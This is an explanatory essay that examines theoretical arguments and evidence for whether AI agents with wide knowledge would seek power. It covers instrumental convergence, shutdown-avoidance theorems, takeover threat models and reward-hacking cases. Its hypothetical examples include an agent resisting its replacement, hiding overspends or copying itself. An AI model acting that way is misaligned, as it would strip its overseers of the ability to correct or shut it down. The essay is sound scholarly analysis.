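# How AI agents aware of the wider universe would behave: theory and evidence

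## What it means for an AI agent to know about the wider world

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues goals with little human supervision. It makes a plan, carries it out over many steps and adjusts when something goes wrong. Some agents have information only about their task. Others also have information about the people who built them, the computers they run on, the Earth, and perhaps a universe large enough to hold other advanced minds.

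Philosophers and AI-safety researchers have made several predictions about how this wider knowledge would affect an agent's behaviour. The agent might seek power over people, because power would help it achieve whatever goals it has. It might behave well in case it is in a simulation where its conduct has consequences. It might cooperate with agents too far away to ever exchange signals with it. Thinking about such agents might distort its beliefs or lead it to defer to their norms. These predictions share a few concepts that are easy to confuse.

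### Agents, goals and utility functions

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines an artificial agent, very roughly, as a system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents in terms of plans, goals, uncertain outcomes and actions such as creating files or delegating work to other agents, but does not mention beliefs. Its definition is probably adequate for managing today's products, but Tarsney's suits the predictions above better because they depend on agents having beliefs.

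In Tarsney's view, a language model on its own is not much of an agent. It becomes part of one when developers add software that gives it an objective, carries out its plans and feeds back the results.

Suppose a company that makes water pumps puts such an agent in charge of its factory budget. The agent can approve purchases, schedule repairs and move money between accounts. Replacing a worn compressor now would cost $30,000. Running it to the end of the quarter would cost nothing if it holds, but there is a 20% chance that it fails and stops the line, which would cost $200,000.

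A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes: it gives each possible outcome a number, and higher is better. If the factory agent's utility is simply minus the dollars spent, replacement scores −30,000. Running the compressor scores 0.2 × (−200,000), or −40,000. An expected-utility maximiser picks the action with the highest probability-weighted utility, so it replaces the compressor. In symbols, it chooses the action *a* that maximises

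EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*),

where the sum runs over all outcomes *o*. The agent's knowledge of the world enters through P, its goals through *u*. Decision theorists disagree about how to read P(*o* | *a*), whether as what the action causes or as what the action is evidence for. The dispute makes no difference to compressors and a good deal of difference to distant copies of oneself.

Tarsney calls expected-utility maximisation a substantive assumption about how an agent pursues its goals, not about what those goals are. Some theorists argue that optimisation will turn any sufficiently capable agent into a maximiser, since agents that choose in other ways expose themselves to sure losses, but Tarsney doubts this. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, tries to do without the assumption. Carlsmith's "agentic planner" uses a model of the world to select actions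 that serve its objectives, or does something similar enough that its behaviour can be predicted as if it did. Its objectives need not be simple, long-term or constant, and it need not contain an explicit formula for them. The Go-playing program AlphaGo meets this definition, but a thermostat does not. This looser standard seems safer to apply to real systems, and it also gives words such as "want" and "believe" a meaning that does not depend on any inner life.

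An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. The factory agent wants a new compressor because a stopped line is expensive, and it would no longer want one if the line could run without it. Much of the worry about power-seeking rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that some instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, serve a very wide range of final goals.

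If the sign of the utility function is flipped, the agent prefers higher costs. It uses the same probabilities and arithmetic, but now leaves the worn compressor running. Being good at forecasting breakdowns gives it no reason to reject the new goal. This illustrates the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states the thesis as the claim that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The thesis has caveats, since a very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

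One objection comes from moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) discusses it as one of four lines of attack on that framework. If such facts exist, a sufficiently intelligent agent might discover them and be moved by them. Bostrom answers that an agent could be superb at means-ends reasoning and still lack whatever faculty makes moral facts motivating. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who does not care about pain on any future Tuesday. The man may be irrational in some deep sense, but he could still be an excellent planner.

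A more recent objection, made in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), is that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive, so evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". The paper argues that stories about a superintelligence devoted to paperclips are therefore highly unrealistic. This doesn't refute Bostrom's thesis, which is about which agents are logically possible, and Bostrom adds that building one with a chosen goal might be hard. The objection may well be right about which agents people are likely to build. Stuart Armstrong, in *Arguing orthogonality published form*, tries to connect what is possible to what people could build. He first argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. He then argues that if humans can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad spectrum of goals, and that the same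 is true of any superintelligence they could build directly or indirectly. His argument doesn't establish which goals training tends to produce.

If the thesis holds, an agent can learn about galaxies, simulators and its own off switch without acquiring a new final goal. The claim that such knowledge would make an agent kinder or more ruthless therefore needs further argument.

### Task, Earth and universe

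The factory agent's knowledge could have any of three scopes. To compare them, suppose that identical invoices for $41,200 arrive on three consecutive mornings.

| Scope of knowledge | What the world model contains | Options it adds | Explanations it adds for the invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Suppliers, prices, machines, the ledger | Pay, delay, query the bill, switch supplier | A billing error, or fraud |
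| The Earth | The company, the developers, the agent's own training and hardware, the off switch | Ask for wider authority, hide an overspend, copy itself to another server | The developers are testing it, or someone keeps restoring it from Monday's backup |
| The universe | Possible simulators, alien civilisations, distant copies of the agent | Behave well for unseen observers, choose as it hopes similar agents elsewhere will choose | The factory, the developers and the Earth are all part of somebody's simulation |

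An agent that knows only about its task cannot consider hiding an overspend, because it has no representation of anyone to hide it from. Each time its knowledge widens, it also gains new hypotheses that compete with the old ones. How it ranks them matters, because a billing error is still by far the most likely cause of a repeated invoice, even if the agent has learned a lot of cosmology.

A test environment falls within the scope of the Earth, even when every object in it is fake, because it is software that developers run on ordinary computers. An agent can suspect that it is in one without thinking about the nature of reality. The possibility that the developers themselves are part of a simulation falls within the scope of the universe.

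Bostrom's *AI creation and the cosmic host* lists what that largest scope might contain: galactic-scale civilisations, simulators, superintelligences, and possibly a divine being or beings. Bostrom uses "cosmic host" for whichever of these have the preferences that dominate at the largest scale. Other arguments require only a large world, meaning a universe or multiverse big enough to contain many agents similar to a given one. These agents don't need to be in contact with each other.

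A budgeting agent has no obvious reason to think about the wider universe. *Modeling distant superintelligences*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment written in large part by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, holds that no known task requires an AI with a narrow role to think about distant superintelligences. It recommends designing the first advanced AI so that it does not. It concedes that a sufficiently advanced system would come to the subject naturally, for instance through the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of alien life. These ideas are available to a language model long before any task calls for them, because its training text is full of people discussing aliens and simulated worlds.

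### Strategic awareness, situational awareness and consciousness

Carlsmith calls the knowledge that matters to power-seeking "strategic awareness". An agentic planner has it if the models it uses to plan can represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping various forms of power over humans and the real-world environment. As a rough test, the agent should be able to answer questions like "what would happen if I tried to stop humans from turning me off" at least as well as a person could. AlphaGo fails this test because it models only the game of Go. Strategic awareness comes in degrees, and Carlsmith also requires that the agent use this knowledge in making its plans. A text predictor that models human politics well but doesn't use that model in any plan of its own would not qualify.

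Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness* describes a property similar to the one Carlsmith defines. An agent with this property understands that it is an AI running on a computer, that its programmers are agents it can model, and that they all exist in a complicated real world that is relevant to its goals. Arbital's definition mostly lists facts about the agent's own position, while Carlsmith's centres on the consequences of power. Both require Earth-scale knowledge but no knowledge of aliens.

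The article treats this understanding as a threshold. An agent below it cannot reason about its off switch because it doesn't know the switch exists. Once past the threshold, the agent can follow the default line of thought: if the computer stops, I take no more actions, so how do I prevent that? But according to a companion article, *Advanced agent properties*, an agent that resists its off switch needs more than these facts. It also needs "widely applied consequentialism", the habit of reasoning backwards from goals to actions across different subjects. Bees can build hives and beavers can build dams, but neither can look at the other's work and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Similarly, the factory agent might have "I run on a server in Ohio" in one part of its world model and never use that fact when reasoning about the budget.

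Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is, how its developers made it and what circumstances it is in now. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument and lists situational awareness as a precondition, meaning that a system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or deployment. Carlsmith's test questions are in the first person, so an agent needs some situational awareness to answer them about itself. That awareness is not enough, however. The factory agent could know its version number and that it is deployed, not being tested, but still not know what control of the company's bank accounts would let it do.

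None of this settles whether AI agents are conscious. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines awareness as the capacity to represent and use information about a target. It proposes measuring awareness as a practical stand-in for consciousness, partly because many researchers regard awareness as a prerequisite. But a prerequisite is not necessarily sufficient, so an agent could pass every test of strategic awareness and whether it has experiences would still be an open question. The predictions about its behaviour do not depend on the answer.

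### Knowing about something and caring about it

For an AI agent, knowing about something is separate from caring about it. An agent knows about something if its world model represents it. It cares about something, in the sense that matters for choice, if its utility function gives different values to outcomes that differ only in that thing.

Suppose the factory agent learns in January that the company will replace it with a newer system at the end of March. The factory makes $2 million a year in profit, and the agent expects its successor to make 5% less. For $50,000 it could commission a consultant's report against the change, which would have a 20% chance of persuading the managers. If the agent's utility counts only first-quarter profit, the report is a waste of $50,000 and it does nothing. If its utility counts profit over the next ten years, staying in place is worth nearly $1 million,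 the report has an expected benefit of nearly $200,000, and it places the order. Both versions of the agent know exactly the same things. Bostrom's own argument that agents will tend to preserve themselves starts from a final goal that "extends some way into the future". (If the long-horizon agent expected its successor to do 5% better, it should help with the handover. Concern for the future does not automatically favour one's own survival.)

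Knowing about distant galaxies is different from caring what happens in them. An agent might have an excellent model of the Andromeda galaxy but care only about processing today's invoices. A deal with its copies there would then bring it nothing it values, even if the reasoning behind the deal were sound. An agent that cared about suffering everywhere but had never heard of other galaxies would not look for such a deal.

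Most, but not quite all, of the predictions require an agent to both know and care about the wider world. Distant facts can matter to an agent with narrow goals if they affect things nearby. If the factory is inside a simulation, whoever runs the simulation decides what happens to the pumps, so an agent that cares only about those pumps has a reason to take an interest in the simulator. The possible problem of corrupted beliefs described on Arbital is similar. An AI that comes to expect that a distant superintelligence is simulating it may change its behaviour because it sees its own surroundings differently, even if it cares about nothing remote.

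So each prediction assumes that the agent has goals of a certain kind, holds certain beliefs, follows a certain decision rule, and acts on all three. For the consultant's report, the prediction assumed that the agent had a ten-year goal, believed the successor would do worse, maximised expected utility, and acted on the result of that calculation. The prediction fails if any one of these assumptions is false.

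Theorists tend to pass quickly over the last link. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, because Thorstad also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Similarly, a factory agent that values honest accounts as well as profit may see that a hidden reserve would be useful but never create one. Thorstad also notes that goal optimisation is not obviously a good model of AI systems. What an ideally rational agent would do, what a trained system says it would do and what that system does may therefore all differ.

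### Where language-model agents stand

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of AI systems on how well each measured what it set out to measure. It rated the evidence for agency "weakly plausible", meaning that there is evidence in favour but with significant flaws. It rated situational awareness "weakly implausible". The methodologically strongest study pointed against situational awareness, and the two positive studies could not distinguish self-knowledge from memorised text. Stricter scoring lowers this rating to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could raise it to "weakly plausible". The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, which the paper describes as a generation behind the frontier.

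Li and colleagues tested 18 models of similar age on 15 cognitive functions and found overall scores from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100. On a smaller set of questions that people also answered, the best model scored 66.8, a group of engineers averaged 66.7, and the median model scored 57.9. The median model beat the human groups on only one function, judging whether a text came from an evaluation, from training or from real use. Of the functions tested, this is the closest to the kind of situational awareness that matters for the predictions. The benchmark's own "situational awareness" category also includes causal inference and planning how to stack blocks, so its totals are weak evidence of whether a model understands its off switch.

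Neither result is a good guide to the agents of late 2026, which are considerably more capable. Carlsmith's condition about use is a harder problem. Any recent language model can write a competent paragraph on what would happen if its operators shut it down, but a question-and-answer benchmark cannot show whether the same knowledge shapes the model's choices when it is managing a budget. Uuk and colleagues advise evaluators to prioritise behavioural tests over self-report for much the same reason.

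## Why wide knowledge is expected to lead to power-seeking, and how far the argument reaches

The argument that wide knowledge leads to power-seeking goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who described the "basic AI drives" in 2008. He expected most highly capable systems to have incentives to preserve themselves, preserve their current goals and amass resources, almost whatever those goals were (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*). In 2012 Bostrom turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis, and his list of convergent goals also includes better cognition and better technology. Most of these goals are ways of gaining or keeping power, meaning the ability to influence what happens, so later writers usually discuss them together as power-seeking.

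The informal argument has four steps:

1. An agent chooses whatever actions it expects to serve its final goal.
2. For almost any final goal, the agent will achieve more if it keeps running, keeps the goal and controls more resources.
3. So almost any agent that understands this has a reason to secure those things, even if it places no value on them for their own sake.
4. Unless other reasons outweigh that one, the agent will act on it.

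Knowledge enters at step 3, because step 2 can be true of an agent that doesn't know it is true. A factory agent that knows only its task can see that cash in the account helps with almost any purchase, so it might build up a reserve. Protecting itself from its operators becomes an option only once it knows about the Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also count space travel as a convergent goal, since an agent that reaches a new region can reshape it or use what it finds there. As the agent learns more, it finds more ways to pursue the same final goal.

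Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* defines convergence relative to a set of beliefs about which policies lead to which real outcomes. Given those beliefs, a class of policies is convergent if at least 90% (an admittedly arbitrary threshold) of the utility functions under consideration have their best *findable* policy in that class. This excludes policies that the agent cannot represent, since it cannot find them.

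An agent can also learn such behaviour without planning. A program trained on a video game can learn to avoid dying, without any concept of death, because runs that ended early received less reward. But this habit works only in situations that resemble the training. Wide knowledge lets an agent find ways to avoid being shut down that nobody trained it to use.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

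The argument depends heavily on the words "almost any" in step 2. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) replaces them with a count. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning (training by reward). The agent's actions move it between a finite set of states, each worth a certain reward. Its total is the sum of the rewards it collects, each multiplied by a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step the agent has to wait for it. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy earns the largest possible total. Shutdown is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave once it enters.

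Suppose the factory agent can either accept shutdown or stay on. Shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on lets it settle into running the pump line, the warehouse or the accounts. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals has no reason to think it prefers any one of these four outcomes, so each has a 1/4 chance of being its favourite. Three of them require it to stay on, so staying on is optimal with probability 3/4. If staying on led to 99 outcomes instead of three, the probability would be 99%.

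The theorems of Turner and colleagues do not require any particular distribution over goals. For example, an agent whose reward function assigns 10 to shutdown, 5 to the pump line, 2 to the warehouse and 1 to the accounts would switch itself off. But those four numbers can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the 10 in only six of them, so 3/4 of the reshuffled functions favour staying on. The same count holds for any four different numbers. When the theorems refer to "most" reward functions, they mean the majority of the reshuffled versions of each function.

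Suppose an agent must go left or right and cannot cross over later, and the futures on the right include a copy of those on the left, with the same structure but different states. The general result is that, for any starting reward function and any discount rate, at least as many reshufflings of the rewards among states make it optimal to go right as to go left. A further theorem applies to many more environments, but only to patient agents, which maximise their average reward over the long run. It implies that such agents tend not to settle permanently in any one particular state. They therefore tend to avoid terminal states, which lead nowhere else. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal for a patient player not to walk straight into a ghost, though most reward functions are unrelated to the game's score.

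The paper also defines power, as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V* is the largest total reward the agent can earn starting from state *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* already, and E averages over reward functions. The fraction at the front stops the figure from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient. If rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. Staying on has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. (It is a coincidence of the even spread that this equals the probability above.)

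An action can give an agent more power and still be the wrong choice for most goals. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which the option with more power (3/4 against 2/3) is optimal less often (1/3 against 2/3). One way to picture the numbers is as a choice between a direct route to two outcomes and a longer route to the same two plus one more. The direct route is better whenever the agent's favourite is one of the first two, which happens two times in three.

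The assumptions are strong. The environment is finite, the agent sees all of it, and it follows an optimal policy, which Turner and colleagues say even superhuman learned systems rarely do in complex settings. An optimal policy is the best one given how the environment really works, so the agent in effect has perfect knowledge of its off switch. The agent must also care about later states, since one that cared only about its next state would be as likely to choose shutdown as not. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents that avoid shutdown would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

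Thorstad objects to the argument's reliance on counting states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and staying on still leads to three, the agent's favourite state lies in Dreamland with probability 9/12, which is 3/4 again. It seems to follow that developers could get most agents to choose shutdown by adding more harmless states to it. A defender can answer that any sensible agent would value the nine states about equally because they are so similar. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer, but it gives up the method of counting states. If we can't predict what an agent will do from the number of states in Dreamland, we can't predict it from the fact that shutdown is a single state either.

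This is a good objection to simply counting outcomes, but it is weaker against an argument that staying on is better regardless of how many outcomes are listed.

### Predicting an agent whose goals are unknown

Tarsney makes an argument of that kind using a decision tree, in which the agent makes choices, chance events intervene, and every path ends in an outcome. Following a plan through the tree gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome. Each situation therefore gives the agent a set of lotteries to choose from, and the agent has more power when that set is larger.

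Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by a random utility function that meets three conditions. It is symmetric, meaning that swapping utilities between outcomes makes a function no more or less likely. No utility function is ruled out in advance. And the random function almost never gives every outcome the same utility, since such an agent would have no goals. A ranking of situations is weakly convergent if an agent with this random utility function is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two situations as the lower. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Tarsney then tests four ways of making "a larger set" precise.

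| Type of power | When situation A gives more power than situation B | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others | Strict |
| Interiority | A extends B's set of lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others, once the outcomes swap labels | Weak only |
| Permuted interiority | A extends B's set in every direction, once the outcomes swap labels | Strict |

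Survival fits the first row. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which is whatever happens without it. A surviving agent can usually get much the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has other options too. Information also fits the first row, because an agent that learns something can always act as if it had not. Money and computing power come closest to interiority, since they improve an agent's chances at nearly anything. An agent that can gain this kind of advantage will also accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

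The inclusion result does not apply to Dreamland, though Dreamland does not reverse it either, because Dreamland offers dreams that staying on does not, so neither set contains the other. A more practical problem is that real choices rarely leave every old option open. An agent that defies a shutdown order and then sits idle is not in the same position as if it had obeyed, because its operators no longer trust it. Tarsney grants that inclusion and interiority will rarely, if ever, rank the options of a real agent.

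The looser, permuted types of power rank more situations, but no ranking covers them all. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two positions. In the first, it can veto one outcome, leaving the other three with a 1/3 chance each. In the second, it can raise one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. An easily pleased agent, which gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the rest 1, gets an expected utility of 1 from the veto and 5/6 from the promotion. A fussy agent, which gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0, gets 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from the promotion, so which position gives more power depends on the agent. Tarsney proves from examples like this that no convergent goal can rank every pair of situations. An observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals will therefore sometimes be unable to predict which situation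 it would choose.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* reaches still weaker conclusions from a similar starting point. It imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are randomly sampled and can concern how it gets things as well as what it gets. In a single choice between any two acts, Sia's desires are equally likely to favour either. Three tendencies appear when there are more acts to choose from or the decision has more stages.

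Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. If an act might lead to many different worlds, its expected utility is an average over all of them, so it tends to be middling. An act that leads to one definite world is more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. This tendency does not obviously favour self-improvement or new technology, because their results are hard to foresee.

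Sia is also more likely to keep its desires than to change them. Suppose it could choose either of two prizes if it kept its present desires, but would take the first if its desires changed. Keeping its desires then gives it the better of two random draws, while changing them gives it a single draw, so it keeps them two times in three. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward and Jen Semler go further than Gallow and deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, and so is not failing to pursue any goal it has. That looks right if rationality only means taking the means to one's current ends. It is less of a problem for Gallow's calculation, in which Sia compares the two futures while it still has its present desires.

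Finally, Sia leans towards acts that allow more choices later. This differs from self-preservation, because an agent with truly random desires has no particular preference for staying alive. Gallow shows the difference with an example in which Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, get the same offer again. If the game can last ten rounds, there are eleven plans: take the safe option at one of the ten rounds, or never take it. Ten of the eleven begin with roulette, so if Sia is equally likely to adopt any plan, it starts with roulette about 91% of the time.

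In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow added, in reply to comments on a draft, that two of these tendencies conflict when Sia considers seeking power. More plans begin by seeking power, but those plans also leave more to chance. Gallow had no idea which tendency would be stronger.

Tarsney's argument predicts power-seeking most strongly when an agent could obtain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser can do better than that, whatever its utility function, so the gaps in the rankings no longer matter. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Whether an agent would try to gain it depends on its chance of success and on what it already has. Suppose its best outcome has a utility of 1, its worst has a utility of 0, and a failed attempt leads to the worst. If the agent expects 0.9 from leaving things as they are, it needs a better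 than 90% chance of success. If it expects 0.3, a 31% chance is enough. The theorems predict little in a world where many strong rivals make most attempts fail. Wide knowledge helps an agent find routes to power, but it also lets the agent see when an attempt is likely to fail.

### Why indifference gives little protection

One agent can have power without harming another. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody loses anything. The case for expecting harm depends on agents wanting different things and drawing on the same resources, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares model directly.

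In the model, the universe consists of separate regions, and humans live in one of them. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it sends there, and its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. Its utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions' final states. It is indifferent to a region if it assigns the same utility to every state of that region.

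In a toy version called the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently ruins that bit and yields one unit of energy. It can spend one unit to flip a 0 to a 1 or back. Suppose the agent cares only about having 1s in the factory, which starts as 000, and is indifferent to a meadow, which starts as 101. Using only the factory's bits, it can get at most one 1, by burning one bit and using the energy to flip another. If it burns all three of the meadow's bits, it can turn the factory into 111, so it burns the meadow.

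The theorems generalise this. If an action in a region returns at least the resources it uses, and the surplus allows a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without it, then every optimal strategy takes something from that region. A little concern for the region does not change this. If the agent gave an untouched meadow a value of 1.5, sparing it would be worth 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, and burning it would still be worth 3. The meadow is safe only if the agent values it at 2 or more. Strong concern of the wrong kind does not protect the meadow either. An agent that also wanted 1s in the meadow would burn or flip nearly every 0 there, regardless of what the meadow's inhabitants wanted.

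Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer several optimistic arguments about powerful AI. An agent that takes the energy in space can also take the energy on Earth, where a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10⁸ joules in plants and other living matter. Writers who argue that a powerful AI would leave humans alone because space holds far more energy therefore have to show that collecting the Earth's energy would use more resources than it yields. In the model, an agent also trades only while trade brings it more than force would, whereas some writers expect trade and cooperation to be convergent goals too.

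This reply depends heavily on the model's simplifications. Only the final state of the universe counts in the model, so the agent loses nothing by waiting. But an agent that wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, to use Gallow's example, has no use for the biosphere, because seizing it would delay the milk. The paper also assumes that the agent is "more or less omniscient". Benson-Tilsen and Soares claim only that a powerful agent would very likely strip a region of its resources if it could figure out how, and they say that their model cannot show when a limited agent would start to behave like this.

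### From useful means to catastrophe

Most writers care about instrumental convergence because of the larger argument it supports. Carlsmith's version has six premises, which Thorstad restates as follows. By 2070:

1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build AI agents with the relevant powers.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned agents, which pursue the goals people intend, than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
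4. Some of the misaligned agents will try to gain power over people, with serious effects.
5. Such attempts will grow until humanity as a whole is disempowered.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

In Carlsmith's original argument, the probability of each premise is conditional on the premises before it, so the probabilities multiply. Someone who gave each premise 80% would put the conclusion at about 26%. Instrumental convergence supports premises 3 and 4. The idea is that power helps with so many goals that misaligned agents will want it, and developers will struggle to find useful goals that power doesn't help with.

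Thorstad's objection distinguishes what would help an agent from what the agent will pursue. Thorstad uses the name Goal Realization for the claim that power would help with a wide range of goals, and Goal Pursuit for the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to seek power. Carlsmith's argument depends on a stronger claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. It says that these agents would seek so much power that their success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. A factory agent that hid a reserve of $50,000 would fit Goal Pursuit, while one that tried to take control of the world's supply of money, metal and electricity would fit Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

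In Thorstad's view, Turner and colleagues' theorems do not establish that AI agents would try to disempower people. At most they show that agents tend to avoid shutdown, which would explain why people could not easily stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. The theorems also treat power as just the ability to achieve one's goals, which an agent would want even if its goal were to help humanity or save the whales. A preference for keeping options open does not clearly favour getting rid of people either. Gallow points out that other deliberating agents tend to create more decisions to make, so a future without humans might contain fewer choices.

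A common reply is that a human may not bother to become a billionaire, because it takes years and usually fails, but a superintelligence could do it easily. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so nobody can say that the drawbacks will be small without assuming something about the agent's desires. That seems too sweeping, because some drawbacks, such as the time and computing power needed and the chance of failure, do shrink as ability rises, and they matter to agents with many different goals. Gallow's point is stronger for drawbacks such as breaking a promise or hurting someone, because greater intelligence does not make an agent mind them less.

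In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin raises a problem with Goal Realization itself. To say that an action promotes a goal seems to mean that it makes the goal more likely than some baseline would. Doing nothing fails as the baseline if, for example, Artie will get a job at Princeton only if he does nothing. Doing nothing then promotes his goal, but it can't make the goal more likely than doing nothing would. Sharadin concludes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other particular action.

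How dangerous a preference is depends on the alternatives. Almost whatever Brett wants, cooking and eating people would serve him better than cooking and eating poison, but that is no reason to fear him unless he has no other options. Similarly, acquiring extreme resources serves almost any goal better than acquiring none, but an agent will rarely face that choice. The dangerous claim would be that extreme resources serve almost any goal better than moderate ones, which Sharadin thinks is false. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop right now is as likely to get it with $1 as with $1 million.

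Defenders can reply that a maximiser can always do more to promote its goal, because any increase in the probability of success counts. With more resources, the gum buyer could guard against the shop being closed or the gum being stale. But acquiring a million dollars takes time, and the buyer wants the gum now. The reply works better for goals without a deadline or a limit, such as keeping a factory supplied with compressors for as long as possible. Sharadin accepts that some goals are like this, but sees no reason to expect that most of a superintelligence's goals would be, and points out that Bostrom's argument was supposed to work without assuming anything about the goals. A safety engineer need not insist on that condition, because companies do build agents for large, open-ended jobs. Sharadin adds that even where a reason to seek extreme resources exists, it is probably very weak.

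### Whether trained agents maximise expected utility

The formal results assume an agent that maximises either total reward (Turner and colleagues) or expected utility (Tarsney, Gallow, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares). The usual reason for expecting capable agents to maximise is the argument from sure losses, which Tarsney attributes to Yudkowsky. Suppose the factory agent prefers supplier A to supplier B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $100 for each switch to a supplier it prefers. A broker can lead it from A to C to B and back to A, leaving it $300 poorer with the supplier it started with. Training that rewards profit would tend to remove such preferences and, supposedly, every other departure from maximisation.

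Tarsney, who doubts this, cites critical work by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales. The argument has at least two weak points. First, training penalises only losses that occur, so if it never includes a broker, the circular preferences can survive. Second, an agent can avoid sure losses without being a maximiser. It can remember the options it has turned down and refuse anything worse than one of them. Or it can be what Gallow calls a resolute chooser, which picks a complete plan at the outset and follows it even when a later step no longer looks best.

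Benson-Tilsen and Soares also point out that exact maximisation is intractable in any realistic environment, and they expect real systems to rely on heuristics and approximations. They discuss a proposal to build agents that "satisfice", accepting any plan above a certain level of expected utility. Such agents might not be safe, because one way to reach that level is to build a powerful maximiser.

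Even a perfect maximiser might avoid seizing power, since its utility function could give a low value to its own acts of doing so. Tarsney concedes that if agents can have preferences of this kind, no goal is absolutely convergent. An observer who knew nothing about an agent would have to consider an aversion to power-seeking as likely as an attraction to it, so the prediction that agents will seek power might still hold on balance. But developers who train an agent to avoid seizing power may have reason to consider an aversion more likely.

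Absolute convergence requires an agent that maximises, but the four-step informal argument requires only one that plans, notices that power would help, and gives that fact some weight. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli similarly extended the theorems from optimal policies to "retargetable" decision-makers, roughly those whose choices change when someone changes their goals. An agent that maximises only loosely could still want to keep itself running, but it is harder to say how much it would sacrifice to do so.

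### Whether training resembles a random draw of goals

Counting reward functions predicts the behaviour of real agents only if they get their goals by something like a random draw. None of the main theorists claims that they do. Gallow grants the assumption for the sake of argument, and Tarsney offers no argument that future agents' goals will be close to random. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but suspect that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking.

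Thorstad objects that reshuffled goals are "motivationally inert", because an agent acts only on the goals it has. Thorstad would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values placed on those two acts would produce a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would produce many more reshufflings that favour a crime. These reshufflings do not show that Thorstad nearly became a criminal, because they matter only if upbringing, or training in the case of an AI, could easily have produced them.

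Known training failures partly support Thorstad. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to value the keys as well, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another learned to chop down trees as fast as possible where trees were abundant, and then deforested places where they were scarce. A third, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. These goals are close to what the designers wanted and far from a random sample of all possible goals.

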